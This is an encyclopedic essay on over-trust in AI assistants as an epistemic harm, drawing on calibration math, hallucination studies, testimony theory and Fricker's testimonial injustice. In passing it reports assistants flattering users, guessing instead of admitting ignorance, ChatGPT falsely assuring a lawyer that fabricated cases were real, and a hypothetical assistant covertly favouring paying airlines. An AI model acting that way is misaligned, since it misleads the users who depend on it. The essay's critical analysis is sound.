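# Over-trust in AI outputs as an epistemic harm

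## What it means to trust an AI assistant too much

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, answers questions in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how text tends to continue. Over-trust in an assistant means believing its output more strongly than the available evidence of its reliability supports. Long before chatbots existed, engineers and psychologists worried about similar over-trust in autopilots and ships' navigation systems. Philosophers have been asking for even longer when it is reasonable to take someone's word.

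Everyday over-trust in an AI assistant is undramatic. According to Travel Weekly's *Is AI coming for tour operator and travel advisor jobs?*, Stevens, of the English tour operator Wayfairer, planned a ski trip to Japan with ChatGPT as his only AI tool. ChatGPT did well at finding onsens (hot-spring baths) but misread a bus schedule. Stevens took the train from Tokyo to Yamagata, a rural prefecture, arrived late at night and was stranded.

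He may have trusted ChatGPT too much, but we can't tell from the missed bus. Over-trust depends on how firmly he believed the bus time and on what grounds, and the story describes only what he did.

### Trusting, relying and believing

The usual distinction between trust and reliance comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with machines. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour. The two tend to go together, but factors such as time and effort can separate them. An operator who trusts a machine may leave it off because switching it on takes too long, and a traveller who has only one timetable may follow it despite doubting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*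 reports Richard Holton's view that to rely on something is to plan around its happening, which a person can do without being sure that it will.

Believing a particular claim is different from trusting the assistant in general or acting on what it says. Stevens could have thought highly of ChatGPT but doubted this one bus time, or thought little of it but believed the bus time because it looked like something from a timetable. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with a language model, codes action and belief separately. A user who reports having booked a flight because of a false claim has acted on it, while one who reports being newly convinced has changed a belief, even if they never book a flight.

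Some evidence suggests that trust in an AI system and reliance on it do not always change together. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on people seeking health information, cites experiments in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on an AI system but had little effect on their trust in it. If this holds generally, a questionnaire about trust is a poor way to predict how much people will rely on a system's answers.

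A user's behaviour is an equally poor guide to belief. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) imagine an assistant that cites an agency's official notice and says applications are due on Friday. The user might ask where the notice gives that date, object that it gives Monday, or carry on. Biswas and Lin call these responses checking, challenging and accepting, and they count a user as accepting even without any sign of agreement. A user who carries on may be fully convinced, or may intend to look at the notice that evening.

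Researchers speak of over-reliance when a user goes along with a wrong answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a behaviour, such as a programmer accepting suggested code with a security hole in it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines it as accepting an AI's incorrect predictions, and under-reliance as rejecting correct ones. A fair definition probably also requires that the person's own judgement or some other source would have done better. By that standard, a traveller who follows an AI's wrong bus time because they have nothing else to go on isn't over-relying on it. Unlike over-reliance, over-trust doesn't require the answer to be wrong.

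### Too much, given what the person knows

Lee and See define over-trust as trust that exceeds what a system can do. That measure is sensible for an engineer who can test the system, but harsh for a user who can't. Suppose a developer changes an assistant without telling users, and it gets worse at timetables. By Lee and See's measure, everyone who was happily using it the day before now trusts it too much, though nothing in their experience has changed. Judging whether people's beliefs are reasonable requires measuring their trust against the evidence they have.

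In an 1877 essay, the mathematician William Clifford described a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea. Clifford argued that the owner would be just as guilty if the ship had been sound and made the voyage safely, because what matters is whether his evidence gave him a right to his belief. One can accept this point about evidence without sharing Clifford's strict view of guilt. Applied to AI, it means that a person who trusts an assistant without adequate evidence trusts it too much, even if its answer turns out to be correct.

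A user trusts an AI assistant too much when their confidence exceeds what its record supports, whether or not the next answer is right. Suppose a user has checked an assistant's last hundred bus times and found eighty of them right. That record supports being about 80% sure of the next one. Being 99% sure is over-trust, even if the bus comes when the assistant said it would. A user who was 80% sure and missed the bus was just unlucky. If the record had been 999 right out of a thousand, near-certainty would have been reasonable even about the one that was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry makes a similar point about trust in people, which good evidence can justify even when the person trusted is in fact untrustworthy.

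Under-trust means giving an assistant's output less credence than the evidence supports. A user who has seen the assistant get eighty out of a hundred bus times right, but gives the next one only a 40% chance of being right, is under-trusting it, even if that bus never comes. Under-trust can also do harm. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. Under-trust also complicates any remedy for over-trust, since a warning that makes everybody a little more suspicious of everything will reduce over-trust in some users and create under-trust in others.

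The word "available" in the definition is vague. A disclaimer under the chat window surely counts as available evidence, as do the user's own past disappointments, but for most people a technical paper on model confidence probably doesn't. There is no sharp line, and quite a few disagreements about whether a user over-trusted are really about how much that user should have tried to find out.

A single answer seldom shows whether someone trusts an assistant too much, so researchers look across many. Calibration is the match between how confident a person is and how often that person is right. Of all the answers someone is 80% sure about, about 80% should be true. (Lee and See use the word for the match between a person's trust and the machine's capability.) Users also need discrimination, the ability to tell an assistant's right answers from its wrong ones. A user who is 80% sure of every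 answer from an assistant that is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which fifth of the answers to reject.

Whether Stevens trusted ChatGPT too much depends on what evidence he had. Perhaps he had seen it give good answers about hot springs, which would be evidence of its reliability on that topic. Trusting it about a late bus in Yamagata on that basis would show a lack of what Lee and See call functional specificity, the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between the different things a machine does. The mistake is easy to make because both answers come from the same assistant in the same tone.

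### Why wrong answers read like right ones

A language model writes an answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the question and what it has already written. Its developers first train it on an enormous collection of text, then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains how confident falsehoods, called hallucinations, arise in the first stage and survive the second.

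The first stage of training is good at teaching models patterns, such as those in spelling, so they rarely misspell words. But a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name, so a model has little to go on if the date appeared once or never in its training text. Kalai and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the share of such facts a model gets wrong after this stage should be at least the share that appeared exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appeared exactly once, at least a fifth of the model's birthday answers should be false, even if the training text contained no errors. Further training can lower that share, as can a web search, although a model can also misread what it finds.

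The second stage of training should teach a model to admit ignorance, but often it doesn't, which Kalai and colleagues blame on how models are graded. Most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that sometimes abstains. In May 2025 they asked three assistants, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, university and year. None had the title or the year right, though all three titles sounded like dissertations in his field.

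*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes another problem in the second stage, when developers adjust models towards the responses that human raters prefer. Raters tend to prefer being agreed with. Its summary also mentions evidence that larger models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, so a model may contain a signal that an answer is uncertain while the reader sees no trace of it.

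*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) found that the wording of AI answers gave readers little sign of which ones were wrong. The study put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each question was asked once in full and once with a key reference missing, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest and got 52% of those answers wrong, but stated an assumption or noted that something was missing in only 27 of 471 cases. Across both versions, three-quarters of the wrong answers carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedges were more common on wrong answers (25%) than on right ones (11%), but a reader who relied on them would have done little better than chance at telling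 the two apart. The models missed 57% of specialist questions and 34% of general ones. These figures should not be read as the error rate of a leading assistant, since half the questions had a piece missing and the researchers had turned the models' reasoning down or off.

Other cues are no more helpful. In about 369,000 exchanges from saved conversations, Biswas and Lin found that 32% of the assistants' answers invoked research, experts or another outside authority, while 1.3% included a written-out web address. Saved conversations can lose links that the user saw on screen, so the true gap may be narrower, but answers still use phrases like "according to the official notice" far more often than they give the user a way to inspect the notice.

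Asking an assistant whether it is sure is a weaker check than it seems, because the system that produced the answer is also the one judging it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions before and after the training that turns a model into an assistant. Average accuracy rose from about 68% to 73%, but the average gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from about 6 percentage points to 22. The models also rated an answer as more likely to be right, by an average of 16 to 27 points depending on how the researchers asked, when the conversation presented it as their own than when the identical answer came from the user.

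Ibrahim and colleagues warn that users mistake polished writing for reliable information. The mistake is understandable because a fluent, specific answer from a person is decent evidence that they know the subject. Bluffing at length about bus routes or case law is hard. But a language model can easily produce a fluent, specific answer even when it is wrong, so the habit of trusting such answers no longer helps users.

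### Taking an assistant's word

Philosophers use the term "testimony" for telling someone something so that they may believe it on the teller's word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* notes that much of what anyone knows about history, science or politics comes from testimony. One tradition, going back to David Hume, holds that a hearer needs grounds from experience for thinking that such reports tend to be true. Another, following Thomas Reid, holds that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is reason not to. Someone new to an AI assistant has little experience to justify trusting it by Hume's standard, and it is far from obvious that Reid's presumption in favour of believing people extends to a machine.

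Credibility is how likely a hearer thinks a source is to be right. A source has a credibility excess when the hearer gives it more credibility than the evidence about it supports, and a credibility deficit when the hearer gives it less. Suppose a station clerk had told Stevens that the last bus had gone, but he had kept waiting because ChatGPT gave a later departure time. Stevens would have given ChatGPT too much credibility and the clerk too little, though only the clerk could mind being misjudged. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls a credibility deficit testimonial injustice when the hearer's prejudice causes it.

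Credibility mostly concerns whether a source is competent, but a competent source can still serve someone else's interests. For this reason, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, distinguish between trust that an assistant has the skills to do what it is supposed to do (competence trust) and trust that the assistant, or the company behind it, has the right motives and commitments towards the user (alignment trust). The bus schedule was a failure of competence. To illustrate alignment, they imagine a user who thinks an assistant books holidays to suit her, when it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for preferential treatment. Every price and departure time it shows her could be correct, so a long record of accurate answers would support her competence trust but give her almost no evidence about whom the assistant was built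 to favour.

Some philosophers think it is a category mistake to speak of trusting machines. They hold that trust exists only where betrayal is possible, and an alarm clock that fails to ring disappoints its owner but doesn't betray her. Gabriel and colleagues still use the word "trust", partly because some users experience the relationship that way and partly because trust in a machine can rest on trust in the people who made it. Whichever side is right, a person can still over-trust an AI in the sense of giving its outputs more credence than they warrant, just as someone can too readily believe the time on a broken clock.

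### Four questions

One question is whether over-trust harms people as knowers by setting back their interest in true belief, knowledge, understanding or sound judgement, even when the answer they trust happens to be true. A second, raised by the case of the station clerk, is whether people are wronged when others discount their word in favour of a machine's. A third is how over-trust affects the spread of false or unverified claims. Stevens's mistake did not spread to anyone else, but the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* submitted fictitious, AI-generated authorities to a federal court, which sanctioned them. The last question is how to measure over-trust.

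Different kinds of evidence are useful for different questions. Philosophical argument can establish what would count as a harm or a wrong, but not how often either happens. In a controlled experiment, the researcher knows which answers are false and can change one feature at a time, though the volunteers usually have little at stake. Surveys record what people say about their own trust. Usage records show what people typed after receiving an answer, so researchers have to guess what they believed. Audits count false answers, which harm people's beliefs only if someone believes them. Documented cases involve real consequences, but they come to light because something went wrong, so they can't show how often things go right.

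All of these share the difficulty of distinguishing over-trust from reasonable deference to a source that is usually right. A person who sensibly follows an assistant that is right 95% of the time will accept some wrong answers, and a study that counts only the wrong answers people accept will classify that person as over-trusting.

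## Whether over-trust harms the person who believes

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant many yes-or-no questions and believes every answer with 95% confidence. If the available evidence suggests that the assistant is right less often than that, she trusts it too much. Over-trust could give her more false beliefs, leave her with true beliefs that are too poorly supported to count as knowledge, or weaken her judgement over the years. She could suffer any one of these harms without the others.

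### More false beliefs

The Brier score, which weather forecasters use, takes into account how firmly a person holds her beliefs, which a count of false beliefs would leave out. Her confidence in each answer is expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Her error is the distance between that number and 1 if the answer is true, or 0 if it is false. The score is the average of the squared errors. A perfect score is 0, and someone who has no idea and puts 0.5 on every answer scores 0.25.

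If the woman is 95% sure of each answer, her squared error is 0.0025 when the assistant is right and about 0.90 when it is wrong. If the assistant is right 70% of the time, her expected error is 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025, or about 0.27. If she were 70% sure of each answer, it would be 0.21. She would score 0.25 by guessing, so she is worse off with the assistant than without it. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, her expected error is about 0.09, almost the same as with calibrated trust.

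If *a* is the assistant's accuracy and *c* is the user's confidence in its answers, her expected error is *a*(1 − *a*) + (*c* − *a*)². The first term remains even if she is perfectly calibrated, because she can't tell which answers are wrong. Over-trust adds the second term, which is 0.0625 when her confidence exceeds the assistant's accuracy by 25 percentage points and 0.0025 when it exceeds it by 5. If she is 95% confident, she breaks even with guessing when the assistant's accuracy is 72.5%, halfway between 50% and 95%.

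All this assumes that she would have had no opinion without the assistant, which is rarely true of people. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* argues that anyone who calls chatbots harmful should ask "Compared to what?" Suppose she would otherwise have used a reference book that is right 85% of the time, and believed it with 85% confidence. Her expected error would have been about 0.13. An assistant that is right 80% of the time gives her 0.18 if she believes it with 95% confidence, so it leaves her worse off even though it beats guessing. Now suppose she would have asked a brother-in-law who is right 60% of the time, and believed him with 95% confidence too. Her expected error would have been 0.36, so even the assistant that is right 70% of the time is an improvement. An assistant's error rate alone can't show whether its users are worse informed than they would have been without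 it.

A person who over-trusts an assistant always does worse on average than one whose trust in the same assistant is calibrated, though perhaps only slightly. The score treats every question as equally important, which is a limitation when one question is about a drug dose and the next is about a film.

### True beliefs that aren't knowledge

On any single answer that happens to be right, the over-truster scores better than a user who is 70% sure (0.0025 against 0.09). If accuracy were all that mattered, she would have gained from her excess confidence, but many philosophers think she still lacks knowledge. In *Chatbot Epistemology*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) imagines someone who, while delusional, gives a friend directions to a coffeehouse on Union Street. By luck, one had opened there the day before. The belief is true, but neither of them knew that a coffeehouse was there.

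If an AI's answer is right, why should it matter to the user that she trusted it too much? Plato raised the same question in the *Meno*, where a man with a true opinion about the road to Larissa gets there as well as one who knows the way. He answered that true opinions tend not to last unless something ties them down. A user who can't say why an answer is right will struggle to defend it when someone contradicts it.

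Schneider argues that chatbots don't give ordinary users knowledge by either of two standards. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain that process. Schneider thinks chatbots fail this standard because they fabricate answers, flatter users and sometimes behave erratically. Internalists of the kind she considers hold that justification depends on what the believer is aware of. By their standard, the user or an expert she relies on would need to know how the system generated the answer, what data lay behind it, that nobody had tampered with it, and how to trace a mistake. Ordinary users can't know these things, and even experts struggle to. Schneider responds to the objection that users could defer to experts' overall verdict, as they do with doctors and textbooks, by arguing that companies keep many models closed to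 outsiders and have reasons to release them quickly and avoid bad publicity.

The internalist standard looks too strict, since patients learn from doctors even though nobody can say how a doctor's brain arrived at a diagnosis. The reliabilist verdict is too general, since a system may be reliable about capital cities and poor on case law, and Schneider was judging the systems of 2024. Her better argument is that updating a model changes the system, so a finding that it was reliable last month doesn't automatically cover this month's version. *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, by Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, gives an example in which the system improved. ChatGPT dated the *Mona Lisa* to 1815 in March 2023 and to 1502 in July, so a user who had learned to distrust it on Renaissance art was relying on outdated evidence by then.

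P. D. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that chatbots frustrate five methods people use to decide what to believe on unfamiliar websites. One is to look for an established authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be one, because it produces text without regard to whether it is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls such speech "bullshit" and distinguishes it from lying, because a liar pays attention to the truth in order to avoid it. *ChatGPT is bullshit*, by Hicks, Humphries and Slater, applies the term to ChatGPT. Another method is to judge by style, but chatbots write fluently even when they are wrong. Asking whether a claim is plausible helps rule out silly answers but gives little reason to accept sensible ones, because a chatbot doesn't mark where it is guessing.

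A more promising method is to test the source on a topic the reader already knows. This makes sense with a human expert, whose knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the reader's does. Magnus found that ChatGPT explained inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, fairly well but went badly wrong on the related "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", a label that appears in only a handful of papers. A reader who had checked the first answer would have had false confidence in the second. The last method is to compare several sources. Magnus argues that asking several chatbots adds little, and that a reader who is going to consult traditional sources anyway may as well skip the chatbot.

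The charge that chatbots are indifferent to truth does not by itself show that people are wrong to believe them. A thermometer is also indifferent to truth, and people are right to believe it. Magnus also maintains that a chatbot models only what people say, not the world. He discusses an experiment in which researchers found that a language model trained only on Othello games had built an internal representation of the board. He replies that a chatbot would have at best a virtual board within a model of all human discourse, where other material could interfere with it. He may be right, but a user needs to know how often that happens. The frequency can vary between models, and his examples come from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023.

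The objection to comparing sources is also weaker now that assistants can search the web. When an assistant links to the right page, the reader can read it without having to search for it. The argument about familiar topics has weakened less, because a good record on one topic is still a poor guide to reliability on a related one. Magnus doesn't claim to have shown that chatbots can never deserve belief.

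Heersmink and colleagues reach a similar position from the study of expertise. Laypeople can't follow a climate model, but they can look at a scientist's track record and interests and at what other scientists think. A chatbot's training data is secret, so it's hard to tell which topics a good track record covers. No expert can vouch for its answers in general either, a problem the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod calls an "epistemic responsibility gap". Heersmink and colleagues accept that the answers are generally accurate, but users have few ways to match their trust to that accuracy.

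*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* describes a future in which AI argues far better than people but isn't reliably truthful. A convincing argument would then be poor evidence for its conclusion, and people could lose their warrant even for true beliefs they reached by argument. This would harm careful people too, so over-trust wouldn't be the only cause.

Over-trust isn't the only way to lack knowledge, since a user who is 70% sure of an answer doesn't know it either. But she still treats the question as open, while a user who over-trusts the AI thinks he already knows the answer and so has no reason to keep looking.

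### Judgement and autonomy

Schneider worries most about gradual harm, which she calls the boiling frog problem, after the proverbial frog that doesn't notice the water warming. She argues that some users come to see a chatbot as a friend and so are more inclined to believe it, though friendliness is no evidence of accuracy, and that companies could exploit this to manipulate them. She expects human agency to diminish as a result. Jacobin's *Movements Need the Critical Thinking That AI Destroys* (2026) reports a related fear from the philosopher Nir Eisikovits, that people who let chatbots form judgements for them will gradually lose the ability to form their own.

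Philosophical argument can't establish that users' judgement is weakening from disuse. If it is, the cause is reliance rather than over-trust, because a user with perfectly calibrated trust who hands every question to an assistant gets no more practice than an over-truster does. Over-trust probably makes things worse, because someone who is 95% sure seldom checks and so seldom finds out that she was wrong. Clifford feared something like this when he warned that people who believe on poor evidence lose the habit of testing things. Losing some skills, such as speed at long division, hardly matters, but losing the ability to weigh sources would be more serious because users need it to judge the assistant.

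Damage to autonomy, the ability to act according to one's own values, can happen quickly. Marchegiani (2024), in *Undisclosed Conversational AIs*, sets out two tests for when a false belief undermines autonomy. Under the intention test, it does if it keeps a person's choice from matching her intention, as when someone who means to go to Oxford boards a train for Cambridge. Under the materiality test, which Marchegiani adapts from the law on medical consent, it does if a reasonable person in her position would have taken the truth into account. Marchegiani applies both tests to people who mistake a chatbot for a human. The essay cites a study in which undisclosed chatbots sold as well as experienced staff, but sales fell by 80% when customers knew they were talking to a chatbot.

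The tests also apply to false beliefs about an assistant's reliability, where they can disagree. Suppose a patient takes the dose an assistant recommends, believing that it is almost never wrong about doses when it often is. Any reasonable person would want to know that, so by the materiality test her autonomy suffers whether or not the dose was correct. But if the dose was correct, she did what she meant to do, so by the intention test her autonomy does not suffer. The materiality test seems to fit the case better, because what is troubling is that she ran a risk she didn't know about.

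### The case for deferring

Much of the case against believing chatbots would also count against believing a pharmacist. Nobody can check everything, and a person who tried would know very little. When a source is right more often than she is, and she has good evidence of that, habitually overruling it will make her right less often. This is true however the source works and whether or not it cares about truth. Mallory, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, allows that it may sometimes be more rational to trust a bot than a fellow human being. Pablo's entry *Principle of epistemic deference*, which points to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, states the more sweeping principle that humanity should defer to a hypothetical superintelligence whenever feasible.

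Under-trust can also do harm. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, someone who has only 60% confidence in its answers has an expected error of 0.18 on the Brier score, about twice that of someone with 95% confidence. A warning that lowered a person's confidence from 95% to 60% would therefore harm them more than their over-trust did.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Benjamin Lange (2025) proposes that some AI systems are reliable enough to count as epistemic authorities. He considers preemptionism, the view that their outputs should replace a user's own reasons, but prefers a "total evidence" view, on which an output is one reason among others. In *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*, he argues that such deference can be rational even where trust is inappropriate. A patient who should not trust a chatbot as she would a therapist may still have reason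 to give its outputs weight in proportion to their demonstrated reliability.

A small calculation shows how the two views differ. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the user alone is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 66% of questions, and when they do, they will be right about 95% of the time. When they disagree, the assistant will be right about 79% of the time. The user should side with the assistant in both cases. But if she discards her own opinion, as a preemptionist recommends, she will be 90% sure throughout and won't notice that the assistant's answer is less reliable when she disagrees with it. To notice this, she has to form her own view before she reads the answer.

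*Experts or Authorities? (2024)* rejects the idea that high accuracy makes an AI system an epistemic expert whom people are obliged to follow. That may be right, but a user deciding what to believe doesn't need the system to be an expert. A stronger objection to relying on a system that is usually right is that its average accuracy may be a poor guide to whether a particular answer is correct. As Magnus points out, a chatbot's reliability varies with the topic, the wording of the question and the latest update.

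Even where the argument for deferring succeeds, it doesn't justify over-trust. If the assistant is right 70% of the time and the woman has nothing better to go on, she should accept its answers and be 70% sure of them. Extra confidence doesn't change which answer she picks, but it can change whether she checks it. Suppose the assistant tells her that there is a train after eleven. If there isn't, she will lose four hours, and ringing the station to check means fifteen minutes on hold. At 95% confidence, she expects to lose only twelve minutes by not ringing, so she doesn't ring. At 70%, the expected loss is seventy-two minutes, so she should.

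### When reliance is warranted

In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) propose three conditions for warranted reliance in high-stakes work, in addition to accuracy. The first is epistemic humility, which requires the system to make its limits clear in a way the user can act on, even when she asks it to confirm an answer. The second is epistemic access, the user's practical ability to inspect and contest the basis of the answer. The third is resistance to epistemic injustice, which requires the system to treat users and affected communities as people whose knowledge counts. Doing well on one condition can't make up for failing another.

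Their account explains well how careful people go wrong. Some users defer because accepting the answer is easiest, but others study a system's signs of reliability and are misled by them. Karnatak and colleagues call this misinformed deference, and telling such users to pay closer attention may only make them focus more on the misleading signs. Even accurate signals can fail if users misread them. When AVA, an assistant for development policy, had about 50 reports to draw on, it declined 40 to 70% of questions, and users concluded that it wasn't very capable. After its library grew to more than 4,000 reports, it declined fewer than 10%, and users could read a refusal as a sign that the evidence was missing.

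It is less clear that all three conditions are necessary. A record of 999 correct bus times out of a thousand gives a user excellent grounds for believing the next one, even if she can't inspect where it came from. The condition about injustice is a reasonable demand on the system's builders, but a system could treat some users unfairly and still give this user ample reason to believe a bus time. Karnatak and colleagues present the conditions as principles and don't specify how to measure them or where the thresholds lie.

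### Who is at fault

A harm becomes an epistemic wrong only if someone is to blame for it. A person can also be wronged without being harmed. If a company knows that its assistant is unreliable on drug interactions but advertises it as reliable, it wrongs a customer who believes the advertisement, even if the one answer she gets is correct.

Sometimes the user is at fault for over-trusting. How much she should have checked depends on the stakes and how easy checking was, so a lawyer filing a brief has less excuse than a teenager settling a bet. But Heersmink and colleagues resist blaming users alone, because part of being trustworthy is signalling what others can rely on you for. *Technological folie à deux* notes that users typically underestimate how much chatbots flatter them. A developer who knows this and does nothing about it bears some responsibility for the resulting over-trust.

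However, a developer has limited control over any particular answer. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues ask who is responsible when users harm themselves or others, and they treat the degree of creators' control as one of the differences between chatbots, novels and video games. The degree of control also matters when the harm is a false belief. If a developer has tested its assistant properly and described its limits honestly, a user who makes an understandable mistake in judging the assistant's uneven record may suffer a real epistemic harm for which nobody is to blame.

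In other cases, both the system and the user are at fault. One of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had supplied were real, and it answered that they were. Karnatak and colleagues count the invented cases and this false assurance as two separate failures of the system, but they don't excuse the lawyers from their duty to look the cases up. Someone who over-trusts a machine may also wrong another person by disbelieving them when they are telling the truth.

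## Whether over-trust in a machine is a testimonial injustice

Suppose the station clerk was right that the last bus had gone, but the traveller believed ChatGPT instead. Whether that is an injustice depends on whether giving one source too much credibility can wrong anybody, which philosophers were already disputing before chatbots existed.

### Fricker's case against excess

Miranda Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, takes her main example from Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In 1930s Alabama, an all-white jury convicts a Black man, Tom Robinson, of rape, even though his lawyer has proved that he couldn't have caused the accuser's injuries. The jurors can't bring themselves to believe a Black man over a white girl. Fricker defines the central kind of testimonial injustice as a credibility deficit caused by the hearer's prejudice about the speaker's social identity. She calls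 such cases systematic, because the speaker faces the same prejudice at work, at school and in court. Other cases are incidental. If a journal's referees are dogmatically prejudiced against a research method, authors who use it still suffer a testimonial injustice, but the prejudice doesn't harm them elsewhere in their lives.

On Fricker's account, there is no testimonial injustice without prejudice. She imagines an ethicist who looks up another ethicist, finds him listed under medical sciences, takes him for a medic and so gives his opinion on a question in ethics less weight than it deserves. Fricker calls this an innocent error. She thinks that even if a hopelessly careless search had caused it, the mistake would have been stupid but not an injustice.

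Fricker also considers people who receive too much credibility. The patients of an overburdened family doctor ask him questions that only a specialist could answer properly. He can't correct their assumption that he knows without damaging their confidence in him, and he worries that his best advice may mislead them. The excess credibility burdens him, but it doesn't wrong him as a knower, because his patients overrate his knowledge. Fricker is less sure about a man from a ruling elite whom everyone has "puffed up" since childhood, until he has become dogmatic and impervious to criticism. She concedes that he has probably suffered a testimonial injustice, but only because many excesses have accumulated, none of which wrongs him enough on its own.

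She denies that a credibility excess is in itself a testimonial injustice, because it doesn't insult or undermine the speaker and because credibility, unlike money or health care, isn't generally scarce. Hearers don't have to work out how to share it fairly, so they only have to match each speaker's credibility to the evidence that he is telling the truth. (In 1998 she had written as if excess and deficit were both injustices, but she changed her mind.) If she is right, the traveller does the clerk no injustice by believing ChatGPT too much. That would require him to believe the clerk too little out of prejudice.

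### How believing one person too much can wrong another

Giving people too much credibility can insult them. Davis (2016), in *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons*, describes a man in a shop who asks another customer where to find dryer sheets. When she says she doesn't work there, he replies that he knows that, but that she's a woman. He credits her with knowledge because of a stereotype, and Davis argues that he treats her as interchangeable with any other woman. Lackey, in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods*, gives the example of a man whom people take for an expert on drugs because he is Black.

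In these examples, the excess harms the person who receives it. The clerk loses out because a rival source receives it, so his complaint depends more on whether credibility is scarce. Medina (2011), in *The relevance of credibility excess in a proportional view of epistemic injustice*, argues that excess matters even if credibility isn't scarce. For Medina, credibility is comparative, so rating some people too highly means treating others as less trustworthy by contrast. He also thinks philosophers should look at patterns over time, because a single conversation may show nothing wrong.

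Lackey goes further and argues that credibility is sometimes scarce. She imagines a research team in which the men judge their female colleagues' reliability correctly but, out of sexism, overrate themselves and each other. The women receive the credibility that the evidence supports, but whenever a man and a woman disagree, the men believe the man. Lackey calls this distributive testimonial injustice and compares it to a tax break. If every citizen is owed $10,000 and the state gives white citizens $20,000 because they are white, it treats Black citizens unjustly even though they receive the $10,000 they are owed.

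Only some disagreements make credibility scarce. If two people disagree about whether a restaurant is open, one of them is mistaken, but both can still be credible. Credibility becomes scarce when it is itself in dispute, as when a woman says that a man raped her and he says that she consented. Believing one of them usually means concluding that the other is lying. In a real case that Lackey describes, police believed the man, charged the woman with making a false report and charged her sister with obstructing justice. They later dropped the charges. Fricker herself calls Tom Robinson's trial a zero-sum contest between his word and his accuser's, which fits badly with her claim that credibility is not a good that people compete for. She could reply that such contests are exceptional, and that the jury wrongs Robinson by underrating his credibility, whatever it thinks of his accuser.

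Lackey's closest parallel to over-trust in a machine concerns experts. In American prosecutions for shaken baby syndrome, doctors testified that only shaking could cause three signs together (bleeding beneath the outer membranes around the brain, bleeding in the retina and swelling of the brain), and that the culprit was the last person with the baby while it was conscious. In 1996 Audrey Edmunds, who maintained her innocence, stood trial on this evidence alone. The court convicted her of reckless homicide and sentenced her to eighteen years in prison. From 2001, research showed that infections and illnesses such as sickle-cell anaemia can produce the same three signs, and doctors learned that hours or days can pass between an injury and the loss of consciousness.

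Lackey argues that the experts' credibility had become immune to evidence. One expert's testimony would outweigh character witnesses, years of blameless work with children and the lack of any other sign of injury to the baby. Believing the doctors in 1996 may not have been a mistake, since jurors had no access to the later research and it is usually sensible to believe doctors about medicine. Lackey holds that hearers must also answer for evidence they should have had, but that can't include research that had not yet been done. The better objection is that no evidence in 1996 supported treating any expert as practically infallible. *A Critical Perspective on Testimonial Injustice* makes a related point about race in criminal trials, arguing that the excess credibility given to prosecution witnesses from the racial in-group should be considered together with the credibility deficit that minority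 defendants suffer.

Dyck (2025), in *Credibility excess as an epistemic injustice*, examines who ends up believing the truth, rather than whether credibility is scarce. In his computer simulations, a community tries to learn which of two actions, such as medical treatments, succeeds more often. Everyone reports results with 85% accuracy, but members of a dominant group treat one another's reports as more accurate than that. This makes the community reach the right answer less often. When it does, members of the dominant group become confident in the answer sooner than everyone else. Learning the truth a little later is probably not much of an injustice. The loss of accuracy is more troubling, because it also affects people who judged every source correctly. Dyck's model doesn't include machines, but something similar could happen to a careful person whose colleagues all over-trust the same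 AI assistant.

### The machine and its user

The assistant itself is unlikely to be a victim of over-trust. Fricker's doctor suffers because he has a conscience, and Davis's shopper because a man ignored who she is. Nothing similar happens to a chatbot when people believe its bus times too readily, unless it turns out that a chatbot can be insulted.

The user is a more plausible victim. Over-trust can harm her beliefs, but that harms her as a hearer, and testimonial injustice happens to speakers. She becomes a speaker when she tells the assistant something or asks it a question. *Testimonial Injustice from Countervailing Prejudices* (Luzzi 2023) mentions Hookway's argument that people can suffer testimonial injustice when they ask questions or put forward hypotheses, as well as when they assert things. Philosophers sometimes call this participatory injustice, because it keeps a person from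 taking part in an inquiry.

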